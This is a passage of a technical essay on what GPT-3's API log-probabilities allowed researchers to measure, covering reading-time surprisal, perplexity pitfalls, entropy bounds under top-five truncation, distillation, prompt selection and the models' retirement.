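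### Word surprisal and reading times

Researchers who study reading use the same scores one word at a time. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, usually in bits:

h(w) = −log_2 p(w | context)

The API returned natural logarithms, so a user had to change the sign and divide by 0.693 to get surprisal in bits. In the example above, " my" has a surprisal of 4.47 bits. If a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs.

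Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets and found that reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability. A drop in probability from 0.2 to 0.1 percent therefore slows readers about as much as a drop from 50 to 25 percent. Much of the evidence comes from low-probability words, so a list of the five most likely tokens would not have been enough for this research.

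In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested whether training models to follow instructions also makes them better at predicting human reading times. They obtained surprisal from four OpenAI models through the API and from 22 models with public weights. The reading times came from the Dundee Corpus, which records eye movements, and Natural Stories, where readers press a key to see each word.

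For each model they fitted two regressions to the average reading time of each word. One used features such as the word's length and frequency, and the other added its surprisal. Predictive power is the improvement in fit from adding surprisal, so a higher score is better. Some of the results were:

| Model | Dundee: perplexity | Dundee: predictive power | Natural Stories: perplexity | Natural Stories: predictive power |
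|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 209.4 | 15.23 | 93.8 | 15.61 |
| babbage-002 | 108.8 | 12.47 | 57.9 | 10.58 |
| davinci-002 | 79.7 | 9.93 | 44.8 | 6.45 |
| text-davinci-002 | 73.0 | 9.35 | 38.2 | 5.30 |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.2 | 8.91 | 44.4 | 5.83 |

The models with lower perplexity on the text were worse at predicting how long people took to read it. Among all the base models, perplexity and predictive power had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.95, depending on the corpus and the measure. Shain and colleagues also found that the smallest GPT-2 fitted reading times better than GPT-3 did. A likely reason is that large models can predict words that surprise a human reader.

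In 32 of 34 comparisons, instruction-trained models did worse than would be expected of base models with similar perplexity. The direct comparisons between OpenAI's models are less reliable because Kuribayashi and colleagues treat davinci-002 as the base version of the two text-davinci models. OpenAI released davinci-002 after announcing the retirement of the text-davinci models, so it is probably not the model they came from.

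The study also shows what the API could not supply. For the open models, the researchers calculated the entropy of the next word, which is its expected surprisal before the reader sees it. Entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so they left it out for OpenAI's models. One variant, Rényi entropy with its parameter set to 0.5, predicted reading times better than surprisal for every open model. It is

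H_0.5 = 2 log_2 Σ_w √p(w)

The square roots give extra weight to unlikely tokens, which are exactly the ones missing from a short list.

### Long documents, different tokenisers and familiar texts

Researchers had to split any document longer than the model's context length, usually 2,048 tokens, and how they split it affected the measured perplexity. If the pieces didn't overlap, the first token of each had no log-probability and the next few had almost no context, so they usually looked less predictable than they are in the full document.

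Overlapping pieces reduce this problem. For a document of 10,000 tokens, a researcher could send the first 2,048 and then move forward 1,024 tokens at a time, counting only the tokens not yet scored. Every token after the first piece would have at least 1,024 tokens of context. This takes nine requests and about 18,200 tokens, compared with five requests and 10,000 tokens without overlap.

When a text is scored in pieces, the log-probabilities from all the pieces should be averaged together before taking the exponential. Suppose two pieces of equal length have average log-probabilities of −2 and −4. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 54.6, which average 31.0, but the perplexity of the whole text is e^3, or 20.1.

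Even a short text can give misleading results if the aim is to compare models with different tokenisers. Suppose two models each assign a 100-word text a total log-probability of −450. One splits it into 125 scored tokens and the other into 150:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 36.6 | 20.1 |
| Perplexity per word | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The models predict the text equally well, but the second has a much lower perplexity per token because the same total log-probability is divided by a larger number of tokens. Kuribayashi and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over the units that had reading times. The perplexities in their table are so high partly for this reason and partly because they gave the models only the current sentence as context. They also excluded the first word of each sentence, so the API's missing score for the first token had little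 effect on their results.

A word's token log-probabilities do not give its exact surprisal, because a space belongs to the token after it and so the word's own tokens do not show that the word has ended. The score for " sun" can include some of the probability of " sunflower", if the tokeniser splits that word into " sun" and "flower". *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) used a published correction and got results highly similar to those from the uncorrected scores. The exact correction needs the total probability of all tokens that can start a new word, which a GPT-3 user could not get from the API's list of the five most likely tokens.

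Scoring a single document cost little. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired services, gives the price of davinci as $20 per million tokens and that of ada as $0.40. Scoring the 10,000-token document with davinci would cost 20 cents if it were split into separate pieces, or 36 cents if the pieces overlapped. A collection of a billion tokens, however, would cost at least $20,000 to score with davinci.

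A low perplexity may also mean that the text or parts of it were in the training data, which outsiders couldn't search. Texts written after the training data ends are safer to use. OpenAI's page for *davinci-002* gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021, so training data up to that date can't include a text from 2022, though the text may quote older material. Both of Kuribayashi and colleagues' reading corpora are older than the cutoff, so some of the low surprisal values from the OpenAI models could come from memorised passages, which human readers would not find equally easy.

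### When the noise between calls matters

The two January 2022 responses gave " John" a log-probability of −4.1053495 with echo on and −4.104846 with echo off. Across all ten generated tokens, some log-probabilities were higher with echo off and others were lower, and the perplexity was 6.09 with echo on and 6.10 with echo off.

Repeating the same echoed request also gave slightly different numbers. In the developer-forum thread *Possible bug?*, a user scored the text "Is this a bug?" twice with text-davinci-003:

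| | Second token | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | −4.2748 | −1.3748 | −3.6292 | −0.9772 | 12.99 |
| Second call | −4.2752 | −1.3745 | −3.6267 | −0.9760 | 12.98 |

Differences of this size don't matter in most work. If the errors on different tokens are independent and typically about 0.005, the error in the average over 1,000 tokens is about 0.00016, which changes the perplexity by less than 0.02 percent. The per-token errors are also tiny compared with the differences between words in a reading study, which are several bits.

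Small differences in the log-probabilities returned by repeated calls with the same prompt matter when a conclusion depends on a very small gap. For instance, if changing one word in a sentence moves the total log-probability by 0.01, that gap could reverse on the next call. Subtracting one score from another, as PMI_DC does, can also make the noise larger relative to the result.

Repeating a call is not always enough to average out the noise. Another user in the thread sent babbage the same prompt ten times. The log-probability of the token " a" was −3.6145 on the first call and exactly −3.6135 on the other nine. The user suggested that OpenAI had several copies of the model and sent each customer's requests to particular ones. If so, repeated calls may reach the same copy and miss the variation between copies. The user also found that ada seemed to return the same values every time, while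 text-davinci-003 could return different values for the same prompt included twice in a single request.

### How outsiders lost echoed scores

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire the original GPT-3 models and the text-davinci models on 4 January 2024. When it made the announcement, its newer chat interface accounted for 97 percent of GPT use through its API. That interface did not yet return log-probabilities, even for generated tokens.

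OpenAI planned to redirect requests for ada and babbage to a new model, babbage-002, and requests for curie and davinci to davinci-002. An old script that requested "davinci" could therefore have kept running after the retirement date and returned another model's scores without an error message. The response includes the name of the model that produced it ("davinci:2020-05-03" in the January 2022 response), so researchers who saved complete responses can check which model they used.

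According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers of its cloud service who had set up the original models before 6 July 2023 had a little longer to use them, until 14 June 2024.

The recommended replacement for text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was useful for scoring supplied text only briefly. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that from October 2023 the model no longer returned log-probabilities for echoed prompts, and that only the base models still did. OpenAI had not yet released the model in July 2023, so echoed scores were available for a few months at most. CAPPr's documentation is consistent with this report because it lists the model as incompatible. The user speculated that OpenAI did not want outsiders to analyse the perplexity of texts they controlled, but gave no evidence.

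After January 2024, babbage-002 and davinci-002 were the only GPT-3 models on OpenAI's own API that could still score a supplied text. In September 2025, OpenAI scheduled both models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

The shutdown appears to have gone ahead. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), published on 7 October, reports that all three models were shut down on the scheduled date. endoflife.date's *openai api models* also lists babbage-002 and davinci-002 as ended on 28 September. By November, OpenAI had removed all three from its list of upcoming shutdowns. Neither outside page reports a failed request to the models, but nothing in them or in OpenAI's list suggests a delay. OpenAI may offer some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so private access may continue in a few cases.

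### What researchers can still repeat

A saved response is enough to repeat much of the original analysis. With the tokens and their log-probabilities, anyone can recalculate the perplexity, switch from tokens to words or characters, or fit a new regression to reading times. If a team saved only the perplexity and the number of scored tokens, the total log-probability is still recoverable as

log p(x_2, …, x_T | x_1) = −(T − 1) · log PPL

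which is enough to calculate perplexity per word for the scored text. Saved scores can't show how GPT-3 would have rated the same text after a different prompt or with more context, and they can't provide a score for a new text.

Researchers can repeat the method with any open-weight model, without paying per token, and get the full probability distribution at every position. For reading research, these models may be no worse than GPT-3. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* compared 30 public models and found that Pythia-70m, with only about 70 million weights, predicted reading times best. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* (2026) names GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the models researchers now use for word probabilities.

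An open model can show whether a pattern reported for davinci also appears in other models, as the link between perplexity and reading times did, but it can't confirm the numbers a paper reported for davinci. GPT-3's score on a particular text can now be checked only if someone saved the response.

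## What five probabilities leave unknown about the full distribution

Echo returned the log-probability of any token a researcher supplied, but some calculations also need the probabilities of other tokens. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, depends on the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary. A list of five tokens leaves out 50,252 of them, though it limits how probable they can be.

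### The missing mass and a ceiling

The limits on a missing answer letter apply to every unlisted token. The probabilities of the unlisted tokens add up to one minus the sum of the five listed probabilities, and no unlisted token can have a higher probability than the least likely listed token.

Suppose the five listed probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.12, and none can exceed 0.03, so the 0.12 must be spread over at least four tokens. It could be spread over thousands, and the list doesn't show how many.

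*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this uncertainty by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of tokens. It proves that, with a large vocabulary, two distributions that produce the same list can differ by the whole missing mass. In the example, one model might give 3 percent to each of four animals and a second model might give 3 percent to each of four cities, and both would return the same list.

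The log-probabilities that OpenAI returned reveal more about the full distribution than logits would have. The logits of five tokens show how likely the tokens are relative to one another, but not how much probability they have in total. If the other 50,252 tokens were all nearly as likely as the fifth, they would hold 99.9 percent of the probability. Nie and colleagues compared logits with log-probabilities on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model they had trained on mathematics problems. With lists of 20 tokens, the possible distance averaged 0.908 for logits and 0.176 for log-probabilities.

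The probability that falls outside the top five tokens varies widely between models and texts. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports that the top five tokens held 88 to 98 percent of the probability across 12 models. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) reports that they missed 30 percent in tests of GPT-2. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* reports a range for GPT-3 that includes a missing share of 12 percent.

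### How far the list determines entropy

The entropy of a distribution, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The five listed tokens in the example contribute 1.15 nats. The rest depends on how the remaining probability of 0.12 is spread across the unlisted tokens.

Entropy falls when probability moves from a less likely token to a more likely one, so the lowest value comes from packing the missing mass into as few tokens as the ceiling allows. Here that means four tokens at 0.03 each:

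H_min = 1.154 − 4 × 0.03 × ln 0.03 = 1.57

If the missing mass is not a whole multiple of the ceiling, one more token gets the remainder. The highest value comes from spreading the mass evenly over all the unlisted tokens, at about 0.0000024 each:

H_max = 1.154 + 0.12 × ln(50,252 / 0.12) = 2.71

Raising e to these values gives 4.8 and 15.0, so the full distribution may be as spread out as one over about five equally likely tokens, or one over 15.

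Researchers often replace the range with a single figure. Applied to the same five probabilities, some common choices give:

| Treatment of the missing 0.12 | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1.15 |
| Rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1 | 1.18 |
| Treat it as one extra token | 1.41 |
| Four tokens at the ceiling (lowest possible) | 1.57 |
| Spread evenly over 45 tokens | 1.86 |
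| Spread evenly over 50,252 tokens (highest possible) | 2.71 |

The first three figures are too low for any distribution that fits the list. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) uses the third treatment to look for errors in text that GPT models transcribe from images. It describes the result as a lower bound but reports that five or ten tokens often make the gap negligible. The ceiling gives a tighter lower bound from the same list.

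Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, leave the missing mass out of their estimate and separately calculate how much entropy it could add. Because they sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens, they spread the missing mass over the unlisted tokens in that group, which gives the 1.86 in the table. That limit applies to their sampling procedure, and the entropy of the network's own distribution could be higher because it gives every token some probability.

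The choice of how to treat the missing probability mass hardly matters if that mass is tiny. In 180,000 tokens that Moslonka and colleagues generated with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the median missing mass fell below 0.0001 by the tenth token. With GPT-3's vocabulary, a missing mass of that size could add only about 0.002 nats to the entropy.

### Guessing the shape of the tail

A researcher can get a single estimate between the bounds by assuming that the probabilities fall in a regular pattern. *Glimpse* (2024), a method for detecting machine-written text, typically takes the top three probabilities and estimates the rest with a geometric or Zipfian curve. In a geometric curve, each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous token's. A Zipfian curve falls more slowly among the less likely tokens.

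In the example, a geometric tail starting from the fifth token must fall by 20 percent at each step, because 0.024 + 0.0192 + 0.01536 and so on add up to 0.12. The entropy is then 1.71 nats. The API's output can't confirm this figure, because a tail that drops sharply and then declines more slowly would fit the same list.

Some detectors use a token's rank instead of entropy. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.12 and echo returns a probability of 0.001 for one of them, at most 120 unlisted tokens, including that one, could be at least that likely. Its rank would be between 6 and 125.

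### Comparing two models

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one model's distribution p differs from another's, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is a sum over every token in the vocabulary. Two models with the same top-token list might have identical distributions and a divergence of zero. But suppose the first model gives 3 percent to each of four animals outside the list, and the second gives each of them one chance in a billion. Those four tokens alone add 2.07 nats, and they would add more if the second model gave them even less. A researcher therefore can't use the lists to calculate an upper limit on the divergence.

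A researcher could still estimate the divergence between two GPT-3 models over whole texts by generating many texts with the first model at temperature 1, scoring them with the second through echo, and averaging the difference in total log-probability. This requires only the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, but the estimate is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by calculating the exact divergence at each position of the sampled texts. An API user couldn't apply that improvement because it requires both models' full distributions.

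The type of access also affects how many queries it takes to estimate total variation distance. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues show that the number their method needs grows roughly with the square of the text's length when only samples are available, but only in proportion to the length when logits are available.

### Training a smaller model on the probabilities

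In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). Full distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position, which gives it more information than the next token in the text alone.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, tested what happens when the student sees only part of that distribution. They trained students with 300 million weights on web text, using a teacher with 3 billion. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better:

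| What the student learned from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 2.81 |
| Teacher's top 5 tokens | 2.96 |
| Teacher's top 50 | 2.80 |
| Teacher's top 300 | 2.76 |
| About 5 tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution | 2.75 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 |

Training a student model on only five of the teacher's token probabilities worked worse than training it without a teacher. The student learns to give unlisted tokens no probability and the listed ones too much. In the entropy example, it would learn to give the top token 56.8 percent instead of 50. The student's calibration error was 7.7 percent with five tokens and 0.7 percent with the full distribution.

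Random draws work better because every token can appear, in proportion to its probability, so the errors average out over training. A GPT-3 user could in principle have drawn tokens this way by sampling at temperature 1. But the student models trained on 10 billion tokens, and the user would have had to draw several tokens at each of those positions. An alternative that avoided this sampling was to give the missing probability to the token that actually came next in the text, which lowered the loss with five listed tokens to 2.78.

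Distillation often uses a temperature to flatten the teacher's distribution, which makes the missing tail matter even more. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. In the entropy example, the top token would then have a probability of 27.6 percent if four tokens held the missing mass, but only 0.9 percent if the mass were spread over the whole vocabulary. *Sparse Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists three ways to handle a truncated list: assume a shape for the tail, rescale the visible tokens, or choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the list. Each adds an assumption that researchers can't check from the list alone.

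Someone can still copy a model's skills when only a limited list of probabilities is available. Nie and colleagues' teacher model solved 44.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 4.0 percent for the model it was built from. Student models trained on the teacher's top-token lists recovered 12 percent of that gain, and those trained on its full distributions recovered 56 percent. Training on the teacher's written solutions, which requires no probabilities, recovered 96 percent.

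### Filling in the list through echo

A user could get the missing probabilities one at a time with echo. Getting the whole distribution at a single position meant appending each of the 50,252 unlisted tokens to the text in turn and scoring the result. Sending several texts in one request reduced the number of requests but not the number of tokens. With a 100-token prompt, this took about 5 million tokens, which cost roughly $100 with davinci, and the user had to repeat the process for each additional position.

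Scoring a few well-chosen tokens was much cheaper and could narrow the bounds considerably. If 20 plausible tokens held 0.09 of the missing 0.12 in the example, the gap between the lowest and highest possible entropy would shrink from 1.13 to 0.32 nats. The ceiling for any one remaining token would still be 0.03, because the user would not know whether the 20 guesses included the sixth most likely token.

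Researchers later found ways to recover unlisted probabilities by raising the scores of chosen tokens, as *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes. OpenAI then changed its API to block these methods.

### Choosing prompts by mutual information

When the possible answers are known in advance, a researcher can discard the rest of the vocabulary. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, did this to choose prompts for GPT-3 without any labelled examples. Their idea was that a good prompt makes the model's answer depend strongly on the input. Mutual information measures this dependence:

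I(X; Y) = H(average answer distribution) − average of H(answer distribution for each input)

Suppose a yes-or-no prompt produces these probabilities of "yes" for two inputs:

| Prompt | First input | Second input | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.368 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| C | 55% | 45% | 0.005 |

Only prompt A scores well. Prompt B makes the model confident, but the model gives the same answer to every input, which is the kind of bias that contextual calibration tries to correct. Prompt C leaves the model unsure.

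The researchers computed each answer distribution using only the tokens that began one of the possible answers, ignoring differences in capitals and spaces. They added up the probabilities of each answer's variants and rescaled the totals to add up to 1. One example asks what an animal in a predicament might choose besides flight. The tokens " fight" (27.9 percent) and " Fight" (6.5 percent) both count toward "fight for life", which has 60 percent after rescaling.

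In that example, the top five tokens hold only 50.7 percent of the probability, and none of them begins "leave home" or "smell prey". Using only those five would raise "fight for life" to 68 percent, give the two missing answers zero, and lower the entropy of the answers from 1.15 to 0.83 nats. The example lists nine tokens from one distribution, so if it came from GPT-3, the team had a longer list than the documented five.

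In three of the eight datasets, including SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, any token could be the answer, so none could be discarded as irrelevant. Truncation could therefore distort the entropies directly. It would not necessarily change which prompt scored highest, because both entropies in the subtraction omit part of the distribution's tail.

Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 prompt templates for each dataset and estimated mutual information from 500 inputs. With davinci, the selected template beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90 percent of the gap between the average template and the best one.

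The same figure was much lower for smaller models, at 64 percent for curie, 11 percent for babbage and 8 percent for ada. With davinci, the correlation between mutual information and accuracy ranged from 0.92 on SQuAD to 0.33 on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The best template on WiC scored only 54 percent, so closing most of the gap there still left accuracy close to chance.

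Sorensen and colleagues' result looks much better than that of Perez and colleagues, whose likelihood scores closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap. But the two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Perez and colleagues had five labelled examples, while Sorensen and colleagues had 500 unlabelled inputs. The Sorensen templates also varied more, ranging from test questions to dialogue and Python code, which may have made the bad ones easier to spot.

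### Shortening the list on purpose

Sneiderman found that five tokens were enough to measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, using models that could return about 99,000 log-probabilities per position. He cut the lists of log-probabilities to lengths ranging from 10,000 tokens down to one and recalculated the calibration error each time.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* is apparently the formal paper on this work, since it describes four models under the same conditions and reports the same follow-up result. It used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 0.02. Passing such a test is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. The largest change in calibration error was 0.00006.

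The paper also explains that the change was so small because a missing letter can affect the rescaled probabilities only to the extent that it had any probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found the same pattern with lists of 200 tokens. At least one answer letter was missing on 21.4 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, but the listed letters held over 96 percent of the letters' combined probability.

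These results don't extend to prompts that leave most of the probability on other tokens, where the list may contain few letters or none.

For answers of several tokens, the formula for combining the token probabilities mattered far more than truncation. Sneiderman compared five formulas, including the product and the geometric mean. For a single model, calibration error differed by 0.15 to 0.29 depending on the formula.

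In a smaller experiment on open-ended text, Sneiderman generated 140 completions, recorded 1,000 log-probabilities per position and calculated how much probability shorter lists missed, but did not measure calibration. The missing mass was about 100 times as large as on multiple-choice questions, and even lists of 20 tokens missed more than 1 percent of the probability at about one position in five. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's, missing 1 percent could add as much as 0.15 nats to the entropy. Sneiderman warns that truncation can also spoil perplexity, but GPT-3's echoed scores avoided that problem.

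A truncated list can still be useful for open-ended text. Shapiro and colleagues trained a small network to recognise false or unsupported answers from their tokens' log-probabilities. Its overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.593 with one log-probability per position, 0.635 with five and 0.670 with 20. The first few log-probabilities contained most of the useful information, although they were not enough to calculate the exact entropy.

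### What a complete list would still leave out

Even if the API had returned all 50,257 probabilities, researchers could not have seen from them how the network computed them. Some research requires seeing that computation or changing the network.

Hidden activations are the numbers that a network's intermediate layers produce as it processes text. Moslonka and colleagues describe semantic entropy probes, small models that use these numbers to predict how much the network's answers would vary in meaning if it were asked the same question many times. With log-probabilities alone, a researcher would have to generate the answers and compare them.

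Attention patterns are measures of how strongly each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Shapiro and colleagues cite Sriramanan and colleagues (2024), who look for signs of false statements in activations and attention maps. Two networks could produce the same probabilities with different attention patterns, so researchers can't infer the patterns from the probabilities.

Gradients measure how a small change to each number inside the network, or to its input, would change the result. Lester and colleagues (2021) used them to tune prompts made of adjustable numbers instead of words. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such methods require direct access to the model, which was one reason they developed their own method.

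Weight edits go further, because the researcher changes the network itself. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues altered weights in a single layer of GPT-2 XL to replace one fact with another, such as the location of a landmark. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3 on training examples they supplied, as Lin and colleagues did for CalibratedMath, but customers could not choose which weights to change.

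API outputs can reveal some of a model's internals. Nie and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of commercial models from API queries, and Finlayson and colleagues worked out the width of a model's hidden layers. Both relied on the simple mathematical relationship between the last hidden layer and the logits. The earlier layers, where most of the computation happens, have no such simple link to the output.
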